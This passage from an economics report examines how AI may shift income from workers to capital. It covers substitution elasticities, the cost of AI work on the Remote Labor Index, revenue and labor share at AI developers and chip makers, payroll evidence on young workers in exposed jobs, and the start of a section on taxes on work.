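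| Higher markups | Industries with weakening competition | Prices rise faster than costs, while hours per unit stay the same |
| Weaker worker power | Industries where unions decline or workers change jobs less | Pay lags behind what workers produce, while hours per unit stay the same |
| Imports | Industries that compete with foreign producers | Labor-intensive work moves abroad |

Timing can also help show whether AI contributed. Suppose the labor share fell 1 point in both finance and restaurants in the five years before 2022, then 4 points in finance and 1 point in restaurants over the next five. The extra 3 points in finance would be consistent with an effect of AI, especially if the gap widened as models improved and companies used them more. A gap that opened in 2015 would suggest an older cause.

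Even then, AI would be hard to separate from other software. *Execution and Evaluation* finds that AI use across sectors has a correlation of 0.92 with cloud computing and 0.90 with specialized software, so comparing whole sectors can hardly distinguish their effects. A better study would compare firms of similar size that already used the same kinds of software, before and after some of them adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that half or more of the very largest firms in finance, information and professional services use AI. Without accounting for size, researchers could therefore mistake the growth of superstar firms for an effect of AI, or the reverse.

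Comparing adopters with other firms would still miss workers who lose leverage because their employer could adopt AI, even though it hasn't. Pay would fall behind in exposed occupations while hours and technology stayed the same, which would look like a loss of worker power from other causes. Surveying employers about whether the option of using AI affected their pay offers could help distinguish the two explanations.

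## How easily can capital replace workers, and can that be measured?

Economists measure how easily capital replaces workers with the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma). Most estimates for past machines are below one, which means that adding more of the same machines raises labor's share of income. Nobody has a reliable estimate for AI yet, and estimating σ takes too many years of data for it to work as an annual warning. It is easier to track the cost of completing a paid project with AI and compare it with what a person charges. The AI cost has probably fallen sharply since late 2025.

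### What σ implies for the labor share

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads companies to use about 5 percent more capital per worker. If σ is zero, they can't substitute machines for workers at all, like a trucking firm that needs one driver for every truck.

Most studies use a production function in which σ is constant:

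Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how heavily production relies on capital. In a competitive market, a unit of capital or labor earns what one more unit would add to output. Differentiating the function gives a(Y/K)^(1/σ) for a unit of capital and (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ) for a unit of labor. Multiplying the first by K and the second by L, then dividing, gives the ratio of their incomes:

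capital income ÷ labor income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When capital per worker grows, there are more machines to generate income, but each generates less relative to a worker's wage. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is below one, the second effect is stronger, so labor's share of income rises.

For example, suppose the labor share is 60 percent, so capital earns 40/60, or $0.67, for each dollar that labor earns. If capital per worker doubles and σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so capital's income per dollar of labor income halves to $0.33 and the labor share rises to 1/1.33, or 75 percent.

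| σ | Exponent | Capital income per $1 of labor income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | $0.33 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | $0.67 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | $0.84 | 54% |
| 4 | 3/4 | $1.12 | 47% |

Wages rise in all four cases because in this function more capital always makes workers more productive. They can fall in models with more than one kind of capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* adds AI while holding ordinary capital fixed, and wages fall only if σ between AI and labor is above about 3. At the paper's baseline σ of 2, 10 percent more AI raises wages by about 0.3 percent and lowers the labor share by about 1 percent. For any σ between 1 and about 3, the labor share would fall while wages rose.

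The labor share can fall even when σ is low, because automating more tasks raises a, which the table holds fixed. If σ is 0.5 and capital per worker doubles, the labor share rises to 75 percent if a stays the same, but falls to 50 percent if new technology also triples a/(1 − a).

### Estimates for past machines

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) gives the best-known estimate of σ above one, 1.25, and uses it to link cheaper machines to labor's falling share. It compares long-run trends in countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. Where the price of investment goods fell faster, corporations' labor share tended to fall more, as the formula predicts if σ is above one. Because the method uses only differences between countries, a worldwide fall in both couldn't produce this result by itself. The estimate barely changed when the paper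 allowed for rising markups.

But the method needs labor shares that are comparable across countries, and Gutiérrez and Piton showed that many countries' corporate figures include housing and self-employed people. Glover and Short (2019) had access to the same data on labor shares and investment prices, and estimated that σ is near or below one.

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) compared factories within the United States instead. Wages differ persistently between local areas, while machines cost roughly the same everywhere. If wages are 10 percent higher in one area than in another, and factories there use 4 percent more capital per worker, then they spend about 6 percent less on capital per dollar of wages, and σ is 0.4. Using censuses of more than 180,000 factories between 1987 and 2007, Oberfield and Raval estimated that σ for a typical factory is between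 0.3 and 0.5.

Local technology could affect local wages as well as the reverse, so Oberfield and Raval repeated the analysis using wage differences that have other sources. For example, people accept lower pay where the climate is pleasant, and growth in other local industries raises factory wages. The estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), which collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but less precise estimates tended to be higher. Imprecision alone should push estimates down as often as up, so this suggests that researchers were more likely to publish high estimates than low ones. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead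 of countries and use data on both capital and labor. Their best guess is 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. At 0.3, doubling capital per worker would raise the labor share from 60 percent to 88 percent.

The last step depends on judgment, as Gechert and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who trusts comparisons between countries would choose a number higher than 0.3, though probably still below 1. The 121 studies also measure somewhat different things, since some cover single firms and others whole economies.

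### Why the same data fit many values

Companies may start using more capital per worker because machines have become cheaper relative to wages, or because new machines can do more. How strongly they respond to the change in relative prices depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, while the improvement in machines is technical change. In 1978, Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that data on a single economy can't separate the two without further assumptions. They explained that the same figures could come from a production function "having an arbitrary elasticity or bias" (quoted in Stewart and Li, *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*), where bias means technical change that favors capital or labor.

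*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that in the United States between 1987 and 2021, capital grew 1.7 percent a year faster than labor, and wages grew 0.9 percent a year faster than the cost of using capital. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, the change in relative prices accounts for σ × 0.9 points of the 1.7, and technical change has to account for the rest.

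| Assumed σ | Due to relative prices | Due to technical change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 points | 1.25 points |
| 1.25 | 1.13 points | 0.57 points |
| 1.9 | 1.7 points | None |

All three rows fit the data equally well, so economists must assume something about technology to choose between them. One method is to assume that technical change follows a smooth path. Stewart and Li tried this on Canadian data for 1961 to 2012 and found several competing solutions and no well-determined value of σ. Young instead assumes that shocks to the productivity of capital and of labor are unrelated, an assumption he calls "heroic", and estimates σ at about 0.5. Oberfield and Raval mostly avoid the problem by comparing factories in the same year, when all of them have access to the same national technology.

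Rapid progress in AI would make the problem worse. Suppose capital per worker starts growing 10 percent a year while wages grow only 2 percent a year faster than the cost of capital. A researcher who assumes that technology hasn't changed would conclude that σ is 5. But σ could be 0.5, with technical change adding 9 points a year to the growth of capital per worker.

Employers need people less in either case, so for measuring leverage it may be enough to assume a value of σ and track the part of the change in the labor share that relative prices don't explain. Oberfield and Raval did this for US manufacturing, where the labor share fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011. They attribute a fall of about 20 percentage points to the unexplained part, which relative prices only partly offset, and find that it grew faster after 2000. However, the unexplained part also includes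 the effects of offshoring, higher markups and anything else that changes the demand for labor, so a jump in it would not show that AI was responsible.

Young also finds that if σ is well below one, the American figures imply that capital became less productive, even though computers improved enormously. He attributes this to automation. In the task model, automation spreads the existing capital over more tasks, which looks like a fall in its productivity. Decades of low estimates of σ are therefore compatible with machines steadily replacing people.

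### Why an economy's σ differs from a firm's

An economy can replace workers with capital even if none of its firms can. Suppose a town has one bakery that uses machines and another that makes everything by hand, and neither can change its methods. If wages rise, handmade bread becomes relatively expensive and some customers switch to the machine-made bread. The town now uses more capital per worker, although the elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero in both bakeries.

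In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model, the two kinds of substitution combine as follows:

σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ for a firm + χ × ε

Here χ (chi) measures how much firms differ in their reliance on capital, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if some use only capital and the others only labor. The letter ε (epsilon) measures how strongly customers react to a firm's price. For 1987, Oberfield and Raval estimate that a factory's σ is about 0.43 and χ is about 0.1. They replace ε with a figure of about 2.9, which adjusts for the materials that factories buy. The formula then gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, which matches their average for industries. The estimate for manufacturing as a whole is between 0.5 and 0.7.

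AI could raise an industry's σ this way. If companies run almost entirely by AI competed with ordinary ones, χ would increase. With the other 1987 figures unchanged, σ would pass one once χ reached about 0.23, which would require much larger differences between firms than Oberfield and Raval saw in manufacturing. But workers at an ordinary company would then lose leverage even if their employer could replace them no more easily than before, because a pay rise would send its customers elsewhere.

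### Why AI may not behave like older capital

All these estimates treat capital as one thing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that this total combines too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI. For example, a delivery company that buys another van needs another driver, while better route-planning software may replace a dispatcher. An average over all the company's capital describes neither effect.

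Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that AI designed to imitate people will replace them more readily than most earlier machines did. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but flying became so popular that airlines employed more pilots. An AI that could fly the plane would reduce the need for pilots.

Brynjolfsson also connects substitution to bargaining power through the ownership of knowledge. When a mechanic knows why a particular machine keeps failing, her employer can't own that knowledge. If the employer can record it in software, it can keep and copy the knowledge without her. This shift could happen before she loses her job, and it wouldn't affect σ until the employer used the software in her place.

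Brynjolfsson also stressed how hard it is to automate a whole job. He cites research on 950 occupations, which found that machine learning could help with some tasks in many of them but could not do every task in any of them. That finding predates today's AI agents, which can carry out long projects by themselves, so it may be of little use for judging how easily AI can replace workers now.

### Estimates for AI and computing power

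The most direct estimate for computing power comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined research computing with staff between 2014 and 2024. In the paper's first model, σ is estimated at 2.58, because the companies used far more computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to salaries.

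Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than salaries as the AI models grew, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, so Whitfill and Wu treat it as roughly zero, meaning that staff and large experiments can't replace each other.

They are cautious about both results, which rest on only 27 observations. For lack of better data, they assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. They also assume that AI did none of the intellectual work before 2025. Their estimates therefore describe how researchers use computers and provide little evidence of how easily AI could replace the researchers.

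*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1.17. The standard error is 1.64, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to about 4.4. Almost all the information behind the estimate comes from one statistic, a decline in the extra pay that educated workers receive. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) found no direct estimates of σ between AI and workers for Latin America, so it tries values from 0.8 to 1.6. In the worked example, the labor share would rise from 60 to 64 percent if σ were 0.8 and fall from 60 to 54 percent if σ were 1.6.

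*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures how much more work a model can take over when developers put more resources into building it. For a task of sorting items into 500 categories, making a small model 10 percent larger increased the labor it could replace by about 2.8 percent. For a medium-sized model, the gain was less than 0.5 percent. This measure can help a company decide how much automation is worth paying for, but it doesn't show how employers respond to prices, so it can't be used in place of σ.

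### The cost of AI work compared with wages

Prices are easier to observe than σ. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. In these data, the number of tokens AI agents used grew by orders of magnitude between January 2024 and April 2026, while the average price per token fell.

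The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a job. If the price falls 80 percent but an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a job, the job costs twice as much. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models or reuse text that a model has already processed, even if no model has become cheaper.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used spending data from Ramp, a business payments company, to follow firms that hired freelancers through online marketplaces in early 2022. These marketplaces' share of the firms' spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

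Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had hardly used them. The heaviest users spent about $0.03 more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. In the next group, the increase was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two. The $0.03 estimate may be too low even by the paper's own numbers, because the heaviest users cut freelancers' share of spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's by 0.8, or about $0.05 per dollar.

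These figures probably exaggerate how cheaply AI replaces freelancers. A firm that spent an unusually large share of its money on freelancers in one quarter of 2022 was likely to spend less later anyway, for instance because a big project had ended. Stevens also can't observe what firms spend on engineers and other in-house costs of using AI. Even a correct ratio of costs would not be enough to estimate σ, which also requires knowing how much firms increase their use of AI when its price falls relative to freelancers' pay.

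### The Remote Labor Index

Tests of finished work come closer to the comparison an employer makes. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was about $630. AI agents receive the same instructions and files the freelancer had. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

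When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1 percent for the same model, a difference of less than one project. With 240 projects, a score of about 16 percent has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise.

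A completion rate lets us estimate the cost of acceptable AI work. Suppose one attempt costs $20 in computing and the client spends $50 checking the result. Dividing the $70 total by the completion rate gives the average cost per acceptable project.

| Date | Best completion rate | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $2,800 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $443 |
| Hypothetical | 40% | $175 |

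If AI completes cheap and expensive projects at the same rate, a client who pays freelancers $600 per project would have lost money by trying AI first in October 2025 but saved money by July. For $200 projects, trying AI first would save money only once it completed more than 35 percent of them. The $600 client's incentive changed even though the price of an AI attempt stayed the same in this example. An elasticity estimated from that client's behavior in 2025 would have been close to zero and of no use a year later.

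The index also includes what Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the total cost of the projects when clients use the cheapest successful method for each. Suppose 100 projects would cost $60,000 in total without AI, and AI can complete 40 of them for $20 each. The saving is 39 percent if those 40 would otherwise cost $600 each, but only 12 percent if they are mainly small projects that would otherwise cost $200 each. Autoflation is therefore a better guide than the completion rate to how much paid work AI can take over, although it leaves out the cost of checking and of failed attempts.

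### Could any of these be tracked every year?

Economists can't usefully update their estimates of σ every year. Karabarbounis and Neiman needed at least 15 years of data for each country, and the factory data in Oberfield and Raval's 2021 paper end in 2007. Even with so many factories, one set of their estimates falls from 0.47 in 1992 to 0.29 in 1997 and is back at 0.45 in 2007. A real change in how easily machines replace workers would be hard to distinguish from swings like these.

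The cost of an accepted AI project relative to a freelancer's price is a more practical measure. The Center for AI Safety has already updated its results within a year, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page presents the index as a public benchmark. Unlike the labor share, this ratio is specific to AI, and it can fall before any client stops hiring people. To keep the ratio meaningful, the organizers would need to add new projects and prices regularly. Freelancers who use AI may charge less than they did for the original projects, and once agents complete nearly all of those projects, the benchmark score will stop rising however much AI improves.

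The kind of work the ratio covers limits what it can show about leverage. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. Freelancers also had little leverage to begin with, since a client can drop them after any project. Employees who know their company's customers and systems are harder to replace, and testing AI on their work would require employers to share internal files, instructions and pay data.

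## Do companies at the forefront of AI need fewer people?

The companies that develop AI and make its chips employ few people for their size, but they are hiring quickly and spend heavily to keep their staff. Companies that use AI show no clear drop in total employment, but they do seem to be hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can do or help with. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

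Writers use "frontier firm" both for companies that develop AI and for companies that use it. A developer's accounts show roughly how much of its income goes to its staff. For companies that use AI, payroll records and other hiring data are better evidence.

### Staff and sales at AI developers and chip makers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its revenue over the previous 12 months was more than $6.6 million per employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI runs on, reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It had 42,000 employees, according to its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*, so its revenue was about $5.1 million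 per employee.

Leading companies used to need far more people. General Motors had more than 600,000 employees in 1955. Google had about 32,000 when its revenue passed $30 billion a year, according to *The first frontier lab files* (2026).

| Company | Employees | Annual revenue | Revenue per employee | In 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1955 | about 620,000 | $12.4 billion | $20,000 | about $250,000 |
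| Google, on passing $30 billion | about 32,000 | $30 billion | $940,000 | about $1.4 million |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | 42,000 | $215.9 billion | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | about 5,300 | about $35 billion | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |

But AI developers are not shrinking. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 people during 2026. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were $3.15 billion, or about $1.2 million a year for each person it employed in September. At Nvidia, only 3.7 percent of staff left during the year, compared with an average of 21.9 percent in the technology industry. Individual employees of these companies probably have a great deal of leverage, because a rival would gladly hire them. But there are few of them,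 fewer than 50,000 at Nvidia and Anthropic combined.

That could change if AI takes over the research. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors in November it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI began to replace researchers, developers might keep releasing better models while their research teams stopped growing. This might not show in total headcount for a while, since companies also hire salespeople and engineers to serve new customers.

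### Why revenue per employee misleads

Much of an AI developer's revenue goes to its suppliers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $55 of every $100 it took in on computing and $19 on its staff. The people who build the chips, run the data centers and generate the electricity work for other companies, so they don't count as Anthropic employees. Neither do contractors who write or grade training examples. If Anthropic had employed 5,300 of these people itself, its revenue per employee would have been half as high, even though each dollar of revenue would have taken the same amount of human work.

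Fast growth makes revenue per employee harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Multiplying that by four and dividing by the same 5,300 employees gives $12.8 million each, almost twice the published figure. A price war would also distort the measure, lowering revenue per employee even if AI were replacing staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares revenue per employee across technology companies and warns that it depends heavily on the industry. Its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are also approximate because it has to estimate their current staff from older reports.

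Value added per employee is a better measure than revenue per employee because it leaves out what a company buys from others. Adding staff costs to operating profit gives a rough estimate of value added. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and staff costs of $3.15 billion, so its value added was roughly $2.46 billion. At an annual rate, that is about $0.9 million per employee, nearly five times the average for American workers but a seventh of Anthropic's revenue per employee. Including depreciation on any equipment it owns would raise the estimate.

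On these figures, Anthropic's labor share was 128 percent, because it paid its staff more than the value it added. The result depends heavily on accounting. Share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier, so it made up at least that much of total pay. National accountants may also count the cost of building a model as investment, which adds to a company's output. The $4 billion counted this way in the last row of the table is only illustrative.

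| Treatment of Anthropic's accounts, first half of 2026 | Value added | Pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay counts as pay | $2.46 billion | $3.15 billion | 128% |
| Share-based pay doesn't count as pay | $2.46 billion | at most $1.25 billion | at most 51% |
| Share-based pay counts, and $4 billion of model building is investment | $6.46 billion | $3.15 billion | 49% |

One-off charges can also change the labor share. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without them, its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. We can't tell from a labor share that changes this much whether the company needs its people less.

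Nvidia's accounts are easier to interpret. In the quarter to April 2026, its revenue was $81.6 billion and its gross profit (revenue minus the cost of producing its goods) was $61.2 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). It spent $6.3 billion on research and development, which would be only about 10 percent of gross profit even if all of it were pay. Pay for sales and administrative staff would add a little, so Nvidia's labor share is probably near a tenth.

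High prices explain much of Nvidia's low labor share. Its customers pay about four times what its products cost to produce, and other companies manufacture the chips. The low share is therefore more a sign of strong demand and little competition than of machines having taken over its engineers' work.

### How a few companies can lower the national labor share

Companies like Nvidia can lower the national labor share just by growing. Suppose firms with a labor share of 10 percent produce 1 percent of the country's output, and the labor share everywhere else is 60 percent. The national share is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 60, or 59.5 percent. If the low-labor firms grow to 10 percent of output, the national share becomes 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 60, or 55 percent. It has fallen by 4.5 percentage points, although no company pays its workers a smaller share of its output than before.

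A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the difference between the two labor shares, 50 points, by the increase in the low-labor firms' share of output, 9 percent. Nvidia's gross profit in the April quarter, at an annual rate, was about $245 billion, or roughly 0.8 percent of US GDP, up from between 0.3 and 0.4 percent a year earlier. By this method, if all of that profit counted as American output, its growth would have taken about 0.2 points off the national labor share in one year, or about half the average yearly fall in the official series since 2000. Nvidia earns some of its profit through foreign subsidiaries and buys services that gross profit doesn't exclude, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it isn't negligible.

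A fall in the labor share caused by the growth of companies that employ almost nobody is weak evidence that nurses or bakers have become easier to replace. It could still matter for leverage over the state, because more of the country's income would come from those companies. Statisticians could publish the labor share both with and without AI developers and chip makers. If only the series that includes them fell, their growth would be the cause, whereas a fall in both would mean that workers elsewhere were affected.

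### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025, provides the most closely watched evidence on companies that use AI. It uses records from ADP, a payroll provider, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI models could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

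Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs had 89 by the end and the others had 110. The authors call this a 19 percent gap, since 89 is 19 percent less than 110. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

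The change barely shows in total employment. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers in this age group had jobs in the two most exposed groups, and the other 43 had jobs in the rest. An 11 percent fall reduces the 57 to 51 and a 10 percent rise increases the 43 to 47, so the total drops only from 100 to 98.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Departures fell in both kinds of job, by at least as much in the exposed ones. The authors find that employers changed how many young people they employed but not those workers' base pay.

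Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude to do. They found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but found no such pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. They suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained on the job, which would explain why beginners are the most affected.

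Another American study, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), found that employment of people under 30 in exposed occupations was about 8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Unemployment among them didn't rise, which fits slower hiring better than layoffs. People under 30 hold about a quarter of these jobs, so the loss is only about 2 percent of total employment in those occupations.

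### Is AI the reason?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and they found the most serious problem themselves. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when they controlled for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI weakened it, controlling for education would hide part of AI's effect.

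Timing is another difficulty. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds in US unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see trends diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall can't just be a return to normal.

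The business cycle offers a simpler explanation. In a February speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted that US job creation had been near zero over the previous year while firing also stayed low. A general hiring slump hurts people who are just starting out, and it could hurt those in jobs exposed to AI more, even if AI had no effect.

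Suppose accounting and retail each employ 100 people aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 every year. Accountants start after college, so accounting needs 25 new hires to stay the same size. Retail needs only five, because 20 of its 21-year-old employees turn 22. If hiring halves everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, accounting ends the year with about 87 young workers and retail with about 97, a gap of ten points.

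However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the data on that age group are noisier. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. These findings make it less convincing that the business cycle explains the whole gap, but it may well explain part of it.

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the same pattern is weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker's 2026 study of government records, which finds a similar pattern by age and industry. A real national effect that is smaller than the one in the payroll sample would fit all of this evidence.

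### What happens at firms that adopt AI?

An occupation can be exposed to AI even if few of its employers use the technology, so some economists compare firms instead. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) followed about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms through résumés and job postings. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms while senior employment kept growing, and slower hiring explained most of the difference.

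This comparison comes closer to testing whether firms that use AI need fewer people, but adopters aren't a random group. A technology company that hired too many juniors in 2021 might later cut back on them for that reason and advertise for AI specialists in the same year. Firms that use AI without advertising for specialists are also in the comparison group, which would make any effect look smaller.

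Denmark has better records of who uses AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Average earnings and hours hardly changed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 1 percent. The study is good evidence that the first chatbots changed little in Denmark, but its data end in 2024, so it doesn't cover the agents that companies use now.

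Results elsewhere are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an American study that, like the Danish one, finds no clear link between AI and total employment. It also cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence from California that layoffs have also risen among exposed workers with degrees, which would go beyond a slowdown in hiring. In July, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) still reported little evidence of job losses across the economy but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to start their careers.

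### Counting AI use and layoffs

In the Census Bureau's regular survey of US businesses, 18 percent said they used AI in the winter of 2025–26. A company counts as a user whether one manager drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents process every insurance claim, so the figure can stay flat while dependence on AI deepens. It can also jump when the survey question changes. Until late 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent of firms said yes. The percentage rose sharply when the bureau began asking about AI used in any business function. The survey doesn't record the age or occupation of a firm's employees, so it can't show who is losing work.

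Layoff counts get more attention than they deserve. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. It attributed about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025 to AI. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI equal less than 0.3 percent of a year's layoffs and discharges.

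The true number could be higher or lower. An executive who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI data centers, whether or not AI can do their work. Other employers avoid mentioning AI because it would anger their staff, or simply don't replace people who leave. Above all, the tally leaves out people whom companies never hired, which is where the largest change appears in the payroll data.

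### Does this hiring lead the rest of the economy?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll figures every month, on the theory that some groups of workers can show early signs of employment trends in the wider economy. For the losses to be such a sign, they would have to spread later to older workers or other jobs, which they haven't done so far. Between late 2022 and June 2026, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

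There are hints of a smaller gap among 26- to 30-year-olds. Their employment grew about 7 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, the difference was 5 points and could be due to chance. The gap will move up through the age groups even if employers treat experienced workers exactly as before, because someone who failed to get an accounting job at 23 in 2023 is 26 in 2026. A fall in hiring of people who already have ten years' experience would be much stronger evidence that the effect is spreading to experienced workers. A slowdown in junior hiring could even increase experienced workers' leverage for a time, since fewer people would be learning to replace them.

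Hiring at AI developers is a poor guide to the rest of the economy, because it mostly reflects demand for AI and the money available to build it. Data on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs are more useful, because they come out monthly and showed a fall while departures and base pay in the same payroll records showed no sign of trouble. For now, they are better evidence about who can get into certain office jobs than about how much the economy needs people. The next general recovery in hiring should help show how much of the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs is due to the business cycle. If employers start hiring young people again in less exposed jobs but not in exposed ones, the hiring slump will no longer explain the gap.

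## Are governments coming to rely less on taxing work?

Rich countries, on the whole, are not relying less on taxing work. Work still supplies about half of their tax revenue, and many of them have been taxing it more heavily. In the United States, the mix of taxes shifted away from work in early 2026 because of tariffs. If AI moves income from workers to capital, the share of tax revenue that comes from work should fall, but so many other things can lower it that a fall alone would be weak evidence of AI's effect.

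### Adding up the taxes on work

The calculation starts with payroll taxes and social security contributions, which employers and employees pay on wages, and adds the part of personal income tax paid on wages. It excludes taxes on corporate profits and property. Economists disagree about whether to count taxes on consumption, such as value-added tax (VAT).

The table applies this to the average member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, in 2023. The amounts come from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). A companion OECD study (2025) splits personal income tax by source in 29 countries. The tax raised 8.6 percent of GDP there, of which 6.0 points, or about 70 percent, came from employees' pay.

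| Tax | Revenue, % of GDP | From work, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Other payroll taxes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
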